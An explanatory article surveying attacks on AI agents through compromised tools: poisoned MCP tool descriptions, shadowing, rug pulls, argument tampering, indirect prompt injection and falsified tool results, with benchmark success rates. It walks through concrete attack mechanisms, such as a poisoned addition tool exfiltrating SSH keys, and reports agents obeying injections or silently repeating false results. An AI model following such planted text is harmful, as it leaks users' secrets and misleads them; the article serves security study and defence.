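# Attacks that manipulate AI agents' reasoning, routing and context through compromised tooling

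## How an AI agent decides, and what compromised tooling can change

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. These agents write code, query databases and book travel. They rely almost entirely on text that other people's software supplies, such as tool descriptions, settings files, notes from earlier sessions and the results of each action. An attacker who writes or alters any of this text can change what the agent does without first stealing a file or a password.

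Compromised tooling is any tool, server, extension, router, settings file or memory store that an agent uses and that an attacker wrote or altered. Its usefulness to the attacker depends on where it sits in the agent's work. Following a small job step by step shows the possible positions.

### One cycle of work

Suppose an agent has two tools: read_file, which returns the contents of a file, and send_email, which sends a message. A user asks it to summarise a project report and send the summary to a colleague.

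That request is a small part of what the model receives. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, first assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before its next output. The harness also registers tools, dispatches calls, handles approval prompts and manages sessions, according to *AGATE* (2026), a paper on defending agents while they run. For the report job, the context contains the developer's instructions, perhaps an instruction file that the user's team keeps in the project folder, any memories from earlier sessions, the descriptions of read_file and send_email, and finally the request itself.

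*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. The harness sends the context to a server that runs the model. The server converts the text into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary, and the model produces new tokens one after another. These tokens, converted back into text, form either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. The harness, not the model, executes the call, appends the call and its result to the context, and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another call.

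The report job needs three passes. On the first, the model outputs a call to read_file with the report's path, and the harness adds the report's text to the context. On the second, the model writes the summary and outputs a call to send_email with the colleague's address and the summary. The harness may prompt the user for confirmation or, under auto-approval, run the call immediately. On the third, the model processes the mail tool's confirmation and generates a message to the user that the summary has been sent.

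The context grows with each pass. In Codex, each new prompt contains the previous one as an exact prefix, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation. A sentence planted on the first pass therefore stays in the context, and the model reads it again before every later decision. When the context becomes too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version of the conversation, which may still preserve the substance of the planted sentence.

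Bolin also noted that the model server's address is configurable. Codex works with any server that follows the same interface, so a company can send its agents' requests through an API router, a service that forwards them to model providers. The router can read both the requests and the responses.

### How tools reach the agent

Agents reach many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Servers offer the tools, and each server can run on the user's own computer or on somebody else's. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, and it runs a separate client to connect to each server. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, counted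 more than 18,000 servers on one marketplace about a year later.

The client first asks the server for its list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally lists the arguments and their types. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server the name and arguments, and the server returns a result. The July 2026 version of the standard, which Model Context Protocol (2026) presented as its largest revision since launch, keeps this pattern. Its rules for tools (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026) also let a server notify clients that its list has changed, and clients then fetch the new one. The model may therefore later read a different description from the one the user checked at installation.

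Under the protocol's rules, a person should always be able to deny a tool call, and clients must distrust a tool's annotations, which are labels such as "read-only", unless they come from a trusted server. A server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, as the protocol's maintainers explained in a post on annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026).

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is designed to keep servers separate. Servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another, so the host keeps the full history and passes each server only what it needs. This limits what a server can learn but does much less to limit what it can influence, because the host puts text from all the servers into one model's context.

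### One sequence of text

The model receives everything in that context as one sequence of tokens. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Subverting Tool Arguments* that instructions, tool descriptions, user requests, tool calls and results share one window, with no strict separation between orders and descriptive text, and that together they influence the next output.

Providers mark the parts of a prompt with role labels. Codex uses four in its opening prompt, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and assistant. Agents also need a label for tool output, which the model should treat as information, never as instructions. Models are trained to prioritize text by its label, but nothing outside the model enforces the ranking.

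*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much weight the role labels carry. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained probes, small classifiers that work on a model's internal activations, to tell the roles apart. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the labels' effect on those activations. When the researchers applied the probes to an ordinary conversation about gardening with an open OpenAI model, the style of the writing outweighed the label. The model's own reasoning scored 85% on the probe for reasoning with its original labels, 83% with the labels removed, and 85% with the whole conversation relabelled as user text.

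The measurement also correlated with the success of real attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least confusion about roles to 70% where they found the most. A further test suggests that style is a cause, at least for attacks that imitate a model's reasoning. When the researchers rewrote fabricated reasoning that had fooled the models, keeping the argument but removing the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

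Older software handles the same problem better. For example, a database that uses parameterised queries can never execute a customer's input as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models have no equivalent boundary because they only ever predict the next token. He thought prompt injection might never be completely fixed, and advised developers to design systems to limit the damage.

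The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the usual attacker was a user typing into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described attacks by a third party, who plants instructions in material that the model will read while working for someone else. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion engines and on applications they built themselves. Bing Chat could read the page open in a user's browser, and hidden text on that page was enough to steer it. Planted text could also control whether and how an application called other services. The demonstrations were qualitative, and the applications of early 2023 could do fairly little on their own. The finding about calls to other services has since become the most serious for defenders, because such calls are now most of what an agent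 does.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an older computer security problem that fits this situation. A compiler at a timesharing company had permission to write usage statistics into its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission to write to the directory, and could not keep them apart.

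A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. The agent in the report job can read the user's files and send mail in the user's name, but the report's writer can do neither. If a sentence in the report leads the agent to mail out a different file, the agent uses the user's authority on the writer's behalf. Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a separate token for each file that both identified the file and authorised writing to it. David C called language models "inherently confusable", because developers cannot remove the confusion from the model in the same way. They can still restrict what the agent can do.

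### Where an attacker can stand

The report job gives an attacker at least seven places to interfere. Most involve a single agent, but the last arises when an orchestrator, an agent that divides and delegates work, hands part of the job to another agent. Google introduced a common standard for such exchanges, the Agent-to-Agent protocol, in April 2025, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

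| Position | What an attacker there controls | Possible result in the report job |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files and settings | Standing orders, connected servers, the address of the model | Every summary also goes to an outsider |
| Memory | Notes that the harness retrieves from earlier sessions | The agent uses a false address for the colleague |
| Tool descriptions | What the model reads about each tool and its arguments | The agent opens a different file |
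| The report | Text that an honest tool returns | Planted instructions enter the context at the end of the first pass, and the model reads them on the second |
| A tool's server | The tool's real behaviour and its results | read_file returns an altered report |
| An API router | Requests to the model and the replies | The recipient changes after the model has written it |
| Another agent | Its self-description and its answers | An untrustworthy agent wins the job and receives the report |

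A position is dangerous only in combination with others. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) borrowed a rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison, who warned about combining three abilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The report job has all three as soon as an outsider can write in the report, because it can already read private files with read_file and send messages out with send_email. The maintainers concluded that risk has to be judged for the whole session, since users routinely combine tools from several servers and a label on one tool cannot describe the combination.

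### Four effects

Attackers in the same position can have quite different effects on an agent. There are four kinds of effect, and each is a difference between the agent's actual run and the run it would have had with uncompromised tooling.

A context effect occurs when somebody adds, removes or replaces part of the text the model reads. It occurs even if the model ignores the change, so injections that reach an agent need to be counted separately from injections that succeed.

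A reasoning effect changes what the model concludes about the facts, what the task requires or whose instructions to follow. Changes in the arguments the model writes into a tool call also count as reasoning effects. If a false note in memory leads the model to write the wrong address for the colleague, the harness's record will show that address in the model's tool call.

*Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) isolates the subtlest form of this. In the attack it defines, the user's task stays the same and no planted text directly commands an answer or a new task, but the model's final answer differs from the one it gives on clean input. For example, a spam filter might read a planted "update" saying that only emails with active links now count as spam, and continue filtering by that false rule. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, planted criteria of this kind flipped 92.7%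 of the spam-detection answers that the model had otherwise got right, and 86.9% when the developers' prompt included a defensive instruction. The same defence reduced the success rate of an attack that openly commanded a new task from 100% to 64.2%. Defences that look for a changed goal can evidently miss a changed criterion. However, the comparison is not clear-cut, because another command-based attack, which shifted the topic gradually, succeeded 100% of the time with and without the defence. The experiment also tested only classification, without tools or actions.

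A routing effect sends the work to a different tool, agent or model. It can do this by influencing the model's own choice. *ToolFlood* (2026) summarised earlier research in which small, systematic edits to a tool's text biased which tool an agent picked. Tool names can also clash. Two MCP servers may each offer a tool called "search", so the standard recommends that clients add a prefix to tell them apart. A router can also cause a routing effect without the model choosing anything, by forwarding a request to a cheaper or hostile model.

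An action effect, the last in the cycle, occurs when the model emits one tool call and something else happens, either because a component on the way rewrote the call or because the tool does not do what the call specified. Investigators can test for it by comparing the call the model emitted with the operation that took place. The comparison is difficult because they may not be able to observe the operation. *AGATE* treats the harness as the natural place to enforce rules, because every action that starts with the model passes through it, but notes that remote services can cause effects that the harness cannot observe.

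These effects often form a chain. *MemMorph* (2026) describes an attack that plants a few records in an agent's long-term memory. Without naming a tool to use, the records alter how the agent interprets its situation, which steers it to the tool the attacker wants. The change in context thus changes the agent's reasoning, which in turn changes its routing. A defender who watches only the final choice sees the agent picking a tool for reasons that look sensible.

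A Google DeepMind paper divides the field differently, by the part of the agent's cycle that an attack targets. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* lists the paper's six categories as perception, reasoning, memory, action, multi-agent dynamics and the human supervisor. Perception and memory both correspond to context effects and differ in how long the planted text lasts. The human supervisor has no counterpart among the four, because an attack on the supervisor's judgement changes what a person approves and may leave the agent's own decision unchanged.

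Three borderline cases test the definitions:

- A backdoored editor extension that copies files with its own code, and never touches the model's input, output or tools, is ordinary malware and produces none of the four effects.
- A router that alters a command the model chose correctly produces an action effect, even though the model read accurate text and reasoned well.
- A tool that merely advertises itself well may win more work, but it produces a routing effect in the sense of an attack only if its text wins calls that an honest description would have lost.

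### Manipulation and theft

Manipulating an agent lets an attacker influence what it does with permissions it already holds, whereas theft gives the attacker a copy of something. The two often occur together, since attackers usually steer an agent towards a file in order to steal it. But manipulation can also cause harm without theft. Suppose a compromised tool removes any mention of a budget overrun from a project report before the model reads it. The agent sends its summary to the right colleague and no secret leaves the company, but the colleague is now misinformed about the project, and changing every password would not correct that.

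Attackers hid code in an update to LiteLLM, a widely used component that sits between applications and model providers. The code stole credentials, environment variables and cloud configuration data. In SC Media's *The LiteLLM attack was a warning shot for Agentic AI supply chains*, Harold Byun of the company BlueRock argued that code in such a place could also influence how an agent makes decisions, selects actions and passes work to other services. That follows from LiteLLM's position, but the damage he reported was theft. The incident is therefore evidence that attackers gained access to the agent's working path, not that they manipulated the agent.

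### Honest tools and hostile tools

It also matters whether the attack is in the content a tool returns or in the tool itself. Dai and colleagues illustrate both cases with nearly the same task, a request to read and summarise a project report. In the first, read_file is uncompromised, but the report contains planted instructions that redirect the agent to fetch a private login key and send it out. In the second, the report is harmless, but the attacker has changed the description of read_file. The agent then passes the path of the key instead of the path of the report, and the tool opens the file named in the call.

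Instructions planted in the report have no effect until the agent reads it, whereas a poisoned tool description is in the context before the first call. Confirming who published read_file, and that nobody has altered it since, may catch a poisoned description. These checks don't help against instructions planted in the report, because in that case the tool works as its maker intended.

A hostile tool can change an agent's behavior even if the agent never calls it. CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a send_email tool that has passed a thorough review. An unrelated tool for calculating metrics carries a line in its description about how to send reports, and the agent adds a hidden recipient to its next email. A scan of the email tool's code would find nothing wrong, because the line is in the other tool's description. The example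 is a security vendor's illustration and comes without a success rate, but the mechanism only requires the model to see the descriptions of several tools together, which is how MCP hosts ordinarily present them.

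## Hidden instructions in tool descriptions

Tool poisoning is indirect prompt injection placed in a tool's description. For example, a metrics tool's description can contain an instruction to add a hidden recipient to a user's email. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the agent-security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025.

Because descriptions enter the context as soon as a server connects, a poisoned tool can influence the agent even if the agent never calls it. Users usually see much less than the model receives, often only a name and a short summary. An attacker can plant a poisoned description by publishing a server that people install themselves, or by using malware to add a server without their knowledge.

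### Poisoning, shadowing and rug pulls

Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack on the code editor Cursor. The researchers connected Cursor to their own server, which offered a single tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained an instruction to read private files and pass their contents in an extra argument that looked like a field for notes. One file held Cursor's server settings, which typically include credentials for other services. Another was an SSH key, which lets its holder log in to other computers. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read the files and sent their contents to the server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed a simplified version, and the key was not visible even in the expanded view.

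In another experiment, the attack worked without the agent calling the malicious tool. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and to a malicious one that offered only addition. The addition tool's description contained a false technical rule about where all email had to go. The agent then sent the user's messages to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient. It never mentioned the change, which appeared only in the tool call's arguments.

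Invariant Labs used "shadowing" to mean that one tool's description alters how the agent uses another. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy of defences, instead uses "tool shadowing" to mean giving a malicious tool a name and description that closely mimic those of a trusted one.

A rug pull is a change to a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. A server can work normally for months and pass a review before it replaces its descriptions. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, current clients do not alert users when a definition changes. An attacker can combine a rug pull with shadowing by using the new description to redirect a trusted tool, so the user's log shows only calls to trusted tools.

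*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) describes reporting rug pulls to the maintainers of MCP's software development kit, who rejected the report. The maintainers replied that the host should protect against them by reviewing tool calls, because the attacker would control any notification of a change. A hostile server can indeed withhold that notification, but a host can compare the new description with the old one without the server's help. Reviewing calls also achieves little if the reviewer cannot see them properly. Huang and colleagues found that the approval dialogs in Claude Desktop and in Cline, a coding agent, require users to scroll sideways to read long arguments in full.

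### MCPTox: how often poisoning works

Invariant Labs showed that the attack was possible but gave no success rate. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, provided the first large-scale estimate in August 2025. They took 45 live MCP servers with 353 genuine tools and built 1,348 test cases around them. (Their counts for the separate attack patterns add up to 1,497, a total that later work on the same data also uses.) Each case pairs a harmless user request with a poisoned tool, and follows one of three patterns:

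- **Hijacking on request** (224 cases). The poisoned tool offers a common function, such as telling the time. When the user asks for the time, the agent opens a private file instead.
- **Hijacking in the background** (548 cases). The poisoned tool poses as a system process, such as a security check, and its description sets a rule for other tools. The user asks for a new file, and the agent first reads a private key.
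- **Argument tampering** (725 cases). The description sets a rule that changes a value in a legitimate call. The user asks the agent to email a colleague, and the agent fills in the attacker's address.

Language models drafted the cases from examples. The researchers checked by hand that a legitimate tool on the server could carry out the malicious action and that the arguments the attack relied on existed. To run a case, they put the poisoned description in the agent's system prompt beside the genuine ones, submitted the user's request and recorded the tool calls the model wrote. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose. Calling the poisoned tool itself counted as a failure because the attack was no longer stealthy.

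The tests covered 16 models in 20 settings, as four models were tested with reasoning mode both on and off. On average, 36.5% of attacks succeeded. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, and Qwen3-14B without reasoning had the lowest, 5.1%. Argument tampering worked best, at 46.7%, compared with 36.7% for hijacking on request and 26.7% for hijacking in the background. Wang and colleagues suggest that tampering is harder for a model to notice because it calls the tool the user wanted, with only one wrong value.

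MCPTox also concludes that an effective malicious description needs a trigger (when to act), an action, and a plausible reason for the action. The main evidence is a comparison with InjecAgent, an older benchmark that plants instructions in tool results. InjecAgent's payloads contain only an action. When the researchers moved these payloads into tool descriptions and tested them on Qwen3-8B, the success rate was 0.1% with reasoning and zero without, while MCPTox's own cases reached 41.8% and 14.0%. A command in a tool result is the newest thing in the context, whereas a command in a description sits among many others and needs something to connect it to the current request.

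The researchers tested one small model and did not remove the three parts one at a time, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much each contributes. But a year later, Shaikh and Montaruli noticed a similar structure in the descriptions that worked best in their own tests, which named a legitimate tool, gave a concrete target and offered a justification. Emphasis seems to matter less. Adding an "important" tag raised MCPTox's average by only 2.0 percentage points, and adding an order to ignore earlier instructions raised it by only 2.6. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the tag reduced argument tampering from 47.7% to 6.4%.

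Models tested in MCPTox rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at below 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the planted text. In another 18.9% of failures it had called the poisoned tool directly, so the description did influence it, though not in the way the attacker wanted. A low attack success rate on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model recognised the attack.

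### Results on 2026 models

The models MCPTox tested are now old. The newest came out in the first half of 2025, and GPT-3.5-turbo dates from 2023. Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in July 2026, and their results look very different from MCPTox's.

Unlike MCPTox, their test also executed the calls. Each agent had a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server with poisoned tools, and a folder containing a planted secret. The researchers ran a web server in place of the attacker's and logged whatever arrived. Of the valid runs, 2,113 (22.9%) counted as successful attacks. In 12.1% of these, the secret verifiably reached the researchers' server, and in another 23.0% the agent contacted the server without delivering the secret. In the remaining 64.9%, the agent made the call but did not contact the server, often because the tool it called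 was a dummy that sent nothing on. The 22.9% therefore mostly measures how often agents followed the hidden instructions, whether or not any data got out.

The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. It was 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, 12.4% for GPT-5.5, 43.7% for Mistral Large 3, 44.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 44.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. The figure for Fable 5 excludes dozens of runs that a content filter at the provider stopped before the model produced any output.

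Refusals had become common in at least one model, Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 runs and cited the poisoned description as the reason. But in 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the call the attacker wanted.

Shaikh and Montaruli also tested whether the software around the model helps stop these attacks. They ran every model through 11 popular frameworks, the libraries developers use to build a harness, and through one plain connection without a framework. None of these 12 set-ups inspected tool descriptions for hidden instructions. Nine had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the other three differed because of incidental design features. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it rejects duplicate tool names, which some of the attacks relied on. AG2's was only 4.6% because its executor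 rarely completed the outgoing call, although the model still wrote it. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as code, had the highest rate, 34.4%.

The researchers filed five reports, including the one on rug pulls, with four organisations, which rejected them all. LangChain's maintainers answered that their library is supposed to pass on exactly what the server provides. Microsoft pointed out that an attacker must already control the server, and that its documentation treats servers as trusted. That position makes sense for a company that writes its own servers, but it doesn't fit well with public marketplaces, where users install servers from strangers.

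Huang and colleagues came to a different conclusion about the software. They tested seven finished client applications, all but one with the same model, and got different security outcomes. They inferred that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their experiment barely varied the model, so it can't support that comparison, but it does show that clients differ. Two of the seven statically validated tool descriptions, and the rest didn't. The two studies are compatible if the protection comes from checks that some application developers add themselves, not from the underlying frameworks.

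### Automated attacks and longer tasks

People wrote or edited the descriptions in MCPTox by hand, but an attacker can get better results by automating the work. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to draft a poisoned description, a second to assess whether it looks malicious, and a third to act as the targeted agent, then uses the results to guide the next draft. The researchers tested this on MCPTox's 548 cases of background hijacking, in which the attack aims to make the agent misuse a legitimate tool without calling the poisoned one. Success rates rose by more than 10 percentage points in 8 of 12 model settings, including from 44.8% to 78.4% on DeepSeek-V3. The highest rate was 84.2%, on GPT-3.5-turbo. Benchmarks with fixed, handwritten descriptions probably understate what a patient attacker can achieve.

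In another respect, the MCPTox results may overstate the risk, because they cover only the model's response to a single request, whereas an agent's real work often takes many rounds. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a poisoned description still works late in a task. Their malicious tool posed as a translator, and its description told the agent to call it whenever a certain piece of corrupted text appeared. They planted that text in a single round of a 20-round task, varying the round from the second to the twentieth, and ran each version 20 times. The small model Qwen-2.5-7B ignored the instruction from the start. Qwen-2.5-72B, about ten times larger, sometimes obeyed in early rounds but almost never later.

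The researchers suspected that, as the context grew, the model stopped mentioning the trigger in its reasoning and so never acted on it. To test this, they started the model's reasoning with a few words about the corrupted text. They call an attack ε-persistent if the agent picks the malicious tool with probability at least ε at every round where the trigger is present. Adding these words raised the attack on Qwen-2.5-7B from 0-persistent to about 0.9-persistent.

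Because an attacker normally cannot write in the model's reasoning, Zhou and colleagues searched for trigger text that would lead the model to produce such a phrase itself. Across seven scenarios on Qwen-2.5-7B, this version succeeded in 33% to 100% of the possible rounds, while the plain version had failed completely in five of the seven. The optimised triggers also remained effective on GPT-5.5, although the researchers had developed them on much smaller models. However, fading is not universal, as the plain version already succeeded in 40% to 100% of the rounds on Llama-3.1-8B.

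### The right tool with the wrong argument

In argument manipulation, the agent calls a suitable tool but passes it a value the attacker chose. For example, it might call read_file with the path of a private key instead of the path of the report the user asked for. The tool does exactly what the call specifies, so an investigator has to compare the call with the user's request, not with the resulting operation.

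Dai and colleagues define the attacker's goal formally. Let *t* be the tool whose description the attacker can change. Given a request, the model outputs a call (*t′*, args), where *t′* is the tool it selected and args assigns a value to each of that tool's arguments. The attacker draws up a list *T* of pairs (*k*, *v*), each made up of an argument's name and the value it should take. The attack succeeds on that request only if

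*t′* = *t*, and args[*k*] = *v* for every pair (*k*, *v*) in *T*.

For the report job, *T* could contain one pair, the argument "path" and the location of the private key. Under this strict definition, the attack fails if the agent opens a different private file in the same folder. Because the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, they look for a tool description that reads naturally and succeeds on as many invented requests as possible.

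An attacker who controls the whole server could change what the tool does, but changing only the description leaves no malicious code for an auditor to find. The attack works only if the agent picks the attacker's tool over legitimate ones, so the researchers had to write descriptions that would also get the tool selected.

Dai and colleagues used a language model to write and revise the tool descriptions, and tested them on tasks from three benchmarks. They counted an attack as successful only if it also evaded five detectors. On GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 model, 62.7% of attacks succeeded by this measure on tasks from MCPTox, 77.8% on a second benchmark and 100% on a third. The 100% figure appears to rest on very few tasks, since the published rates for that benchmark are multiples of one sixteenth.

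Averaged over six models, the rate was 63.8% on MCPTox and 93.8% on the third benchmark. The researchers attribute the gap to the wording of the requests. Users in MCPTox state the exact value they want, such as the full path of a report, while requests in the other two benchmarks leave it open. Specific requests therefore seem to give users some protection, but far from enough. Filters that look for commands tend to miss descriptions that present the attacker's value as ordinary documentation.

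Other work also suggests that arguments are a weak point. Tampering with them was the most successful attack pattern in MCPTox. The corresponding class of attacks had the highest success rate in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, at 51.9%, although that figure comes from only about 200 runs.

### Are more capable models easier to poison?

Wang and colleagues argued that more capable models are often more susceptible to tool poisoning, because the attack exploits their ability to follow instructions. Li and colleagues drew a similar conclusion. The argument seems plausible because an agent has to follow tool descriptions to be useful, since they explain how to fill in arguments and what to do first. A better model follows these descriptions more faithfully, including any poisoned rules it cannot tell from genuine ones.

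Qwen3 is the best model for checking whether attack success rates really rise with capability, because both teams tested it at several sizes with reasoning on and off. The table gives the success rates. MCP-ITP's figures are for its automated descriptions and cover only background hijacking.

| Qwen3 model | MCPTox, reasoning off | MCPTox, reasoning on | MCP-ITP, reasoning off | MCP-ITP, reasoning on |
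|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.0% | 41.8% | 7.4% | 40.5% |
| 14B | 5.1% | 27.1% | not tested | not tested |
| 32B | 23.7% | 58.5% | 28.8% | 69.9% |
| 235B | 17.2% | 50.6% | 16.5% | 45.3% |

Reasoning made all of these models more vulnerable, by 22 to 41 percentage points. Model size had no consistent effect. The 14B model did better than the 8B, and the largest model did better than the 32B in both studies. Comparisons between model families show no clear pattern either. In MCPTox, attacks succeeded 70.2% of the time on Phi-4, a fairly small Microsoft model, and 34.3% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was among the strongest models tested.

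GPT-3.5-turbo is a particular problem for the argument that weak models are too clumsy to be manipulated. It was one of the safer models in MCPTox, at 14.9%, but the most vulnerable in MCP-ITP. The results differ even for the same handwritten cases of background hijacking. MCPTox recorded between 1.2% and 6.8% for this model, depending on the wording, while MCP-ITP recorded 48.2%. A gap that large suggests that details of the set-up can matter more than the model's capability.

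Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox and 3.6% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. The attacks differed, which could explain the gap. Another possible explanation is that the model had trouble using the tools in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, because a model that struggles to use tools will also struggle to carry out an attack. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure whether each model could complete the tasks without any poisoning, so a low success rate could reflect poor tool use rather than resistance to attack. Among weaker models, this could make vulnerability appear to rise with capability, but that pattern would not show whether the same is true of models that use tools competently.

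A model can tell a poisoned rule from a genuine one by its content, at least when the attack is blatant. Few users want an addition tool to receive their login keys, and Opus 4.8 cited the poisoned description in hundreds of refusals. Shaikh and Montaruli repeat the older premise that models cannot make this distinction, as a warning about future models. They argue that the protocol gives the model no label to separate a user's instruction from an identical one in a tool description.

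Attack success rates fell with newer models at Anthropic, from 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.9% for Sonnet 5, but rose at Mistral, from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. Shaikh and Montaruli think this difference most likely reflects how much each provider invests in alignment, rather than the size or age of the model.

Studies of other kinds of planted text support this reading. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and a model's family and training mattered more than its capability. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in files and terminal output and tested 19 models. Attack success had a correlation of −0.28 with a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general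 knowledge and reasoning, so stronger models were, if anything, slightly safer.

The effect of reasoning may also have reversed. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents in a shopping environment that steered them away from the best purchase. GPT-5.6-Sol made the best purchase 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. As effort increased, GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7% to about 50% and then levelled off. This evidence is only indirect, because the agents were resisting sales tactics rather than poisoned tool descriptions. Still, it suggests that the Qwen3 results may hold only for some models from early 2025.

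The low rates for recent Claude models may not hold for other attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli built their scenarios from published techniques and used the same ones on every model, and they acknowledge that some models may have seen similar attacks in training. Dai and colleagues generated subtler tool descriptions, and more capable models were neither much more nor much less vulnerable to them. On tasks from MCPTox, these descriptions succeeded 62.7% of the time against both GPT-5.6-Luna and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Dai and colleagues did not test any Claude models, so it is unclear whether the models that reliably refuse a crude instruction would also notice a false but ordinary-looking line of documentation.

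## Tools that mislead through their results

An attacker can also manipulate an agent through what a tool returns. If the result contains an instruction, the attack works only if the model obeys it, but if the result contains false information, the agent can be misled while doing exactly what the user asked. Most defences against prompt injection look for instructions, so they tend to miss false information.

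### An order and a false fact

Suppose the agent in the report job also has find_contact, a tool that looks up email addresses, and an attacker wants to read the summary.

An attacker could make the read_file tool return a report with an added instruction to copy in another recipient. If the model follows the instruction, the harness's log will show a recipient the user never mentioned.

The attacker could instead leave read_file alone and have find_contact return the wrong address for the colleague. The agent then writes an accurate summary and sends it to that address, following the user's instructions throughout. The two attacks can be distinguished by asking whether the agent would have acted correctly if everything in the result were true. It would have with the false address but not with the extra sentence, because the text of a report doesn't authorize anyone to choose who receives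 the user's mail.

A filter that scans results for commands or for sentences addressed to an AI would find neither in the reply from find_contact. The reply is a well-formed email address, as an uncompromised tool would return, and nothing in the text shows that it belongs to the wrong person. To catch it, the filter would have to check the address against a second source. A monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's request has the same problem, since the agent appears to be sending the summary to the right colleague.

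Most recent models resist injected orders fairly well. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed attacks that outsiders had hidden in real GitHub projects. Four of the five current models tested never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth, a small and fast model, did so in about one in five cases, and models of that type are a natural choice for agents that process every new bug report. The attacks on it worked especially well when the hidden text forged the agent's own verdict, which is more like stating a false fact than giving an order.

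Planted instructions still work in some settings. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park used the term "return-to-tool" for those that turn an agent's approved tools against the organisation it serves. In one of Trend Micro's demonstrations, text hidden in a passport image led agents to leak other customers' records. The attack fully or partly succeeded against nearly every vendor in tests on 13 frontier models.

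### How readily agents accept false results

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with a web search tool, a second agent that summarised documents, and a code executor that did arithmetic. They altered only the part of each result that mattered to the answer. When the false content was plausible, the models carried it into their final answers 68.0% of the time when it came from search, 40.1% when it came from the second agent and 35.5% when it came from the code executor.

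People give agents search tools to find out things the model doesn't know, so accepting a search result is not a fault in itself. The researchers therefore separately analyzed the questions that each model answered correctly without a tool. False search results still replaced the right answer 56.4% of the time, and false calculations did so 33.5% of the time. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results.

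More capable models did only slightly better. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted plausible false search results about half the time, and in 33% to 40% of cases gave up answers they had known. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, instructions hidden in tool descriptions succeeded less than 2% of the time on the same two Claude models. The two experiments are not directly comparable, since repeating a wrong fact is usually less serious than leaking a key. But they suggest that a model can learn to resist hidden instructions without becoming much less likely to accept false tool results.

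The models often noticed that something was wrong but rarely told users. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models had adopted a false calculation. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of these runs and contained the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content included a warning.

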